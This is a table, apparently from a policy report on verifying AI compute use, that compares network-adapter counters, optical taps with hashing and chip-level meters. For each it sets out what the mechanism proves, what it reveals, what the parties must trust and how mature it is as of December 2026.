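| What they can prove | How many bytes an adapter exchanged, with how many peers and when | That stored data matches what crossed a link and, after a rerun, that the declared job could have produced it | How many operations a chip performed and, in some designs, whether the job followed a rule |
| What they reveal to the Verifier | Traffic and timing, which can indicate the size of a model or a business | Hashes and the results of challenges, although the Prover must keep the original data | A count or a yes-or-no answer, depending on the design |
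| What the parties must trust | The card, its maker and firmware, and the list of adapters | Their own processors, optical parts they can inspect, and guards who rule out other routes | The maker of the chip or added processor, and its protection against tampering |
| What exists in December 2026 | Counters and firmware attestation in products, but no known system that signs totals for a Verifier | Prototype taps and hashing tests at 400 gigabits per second, but no complete gateway | Debugging counters in products, but no tamper-resistant meter |
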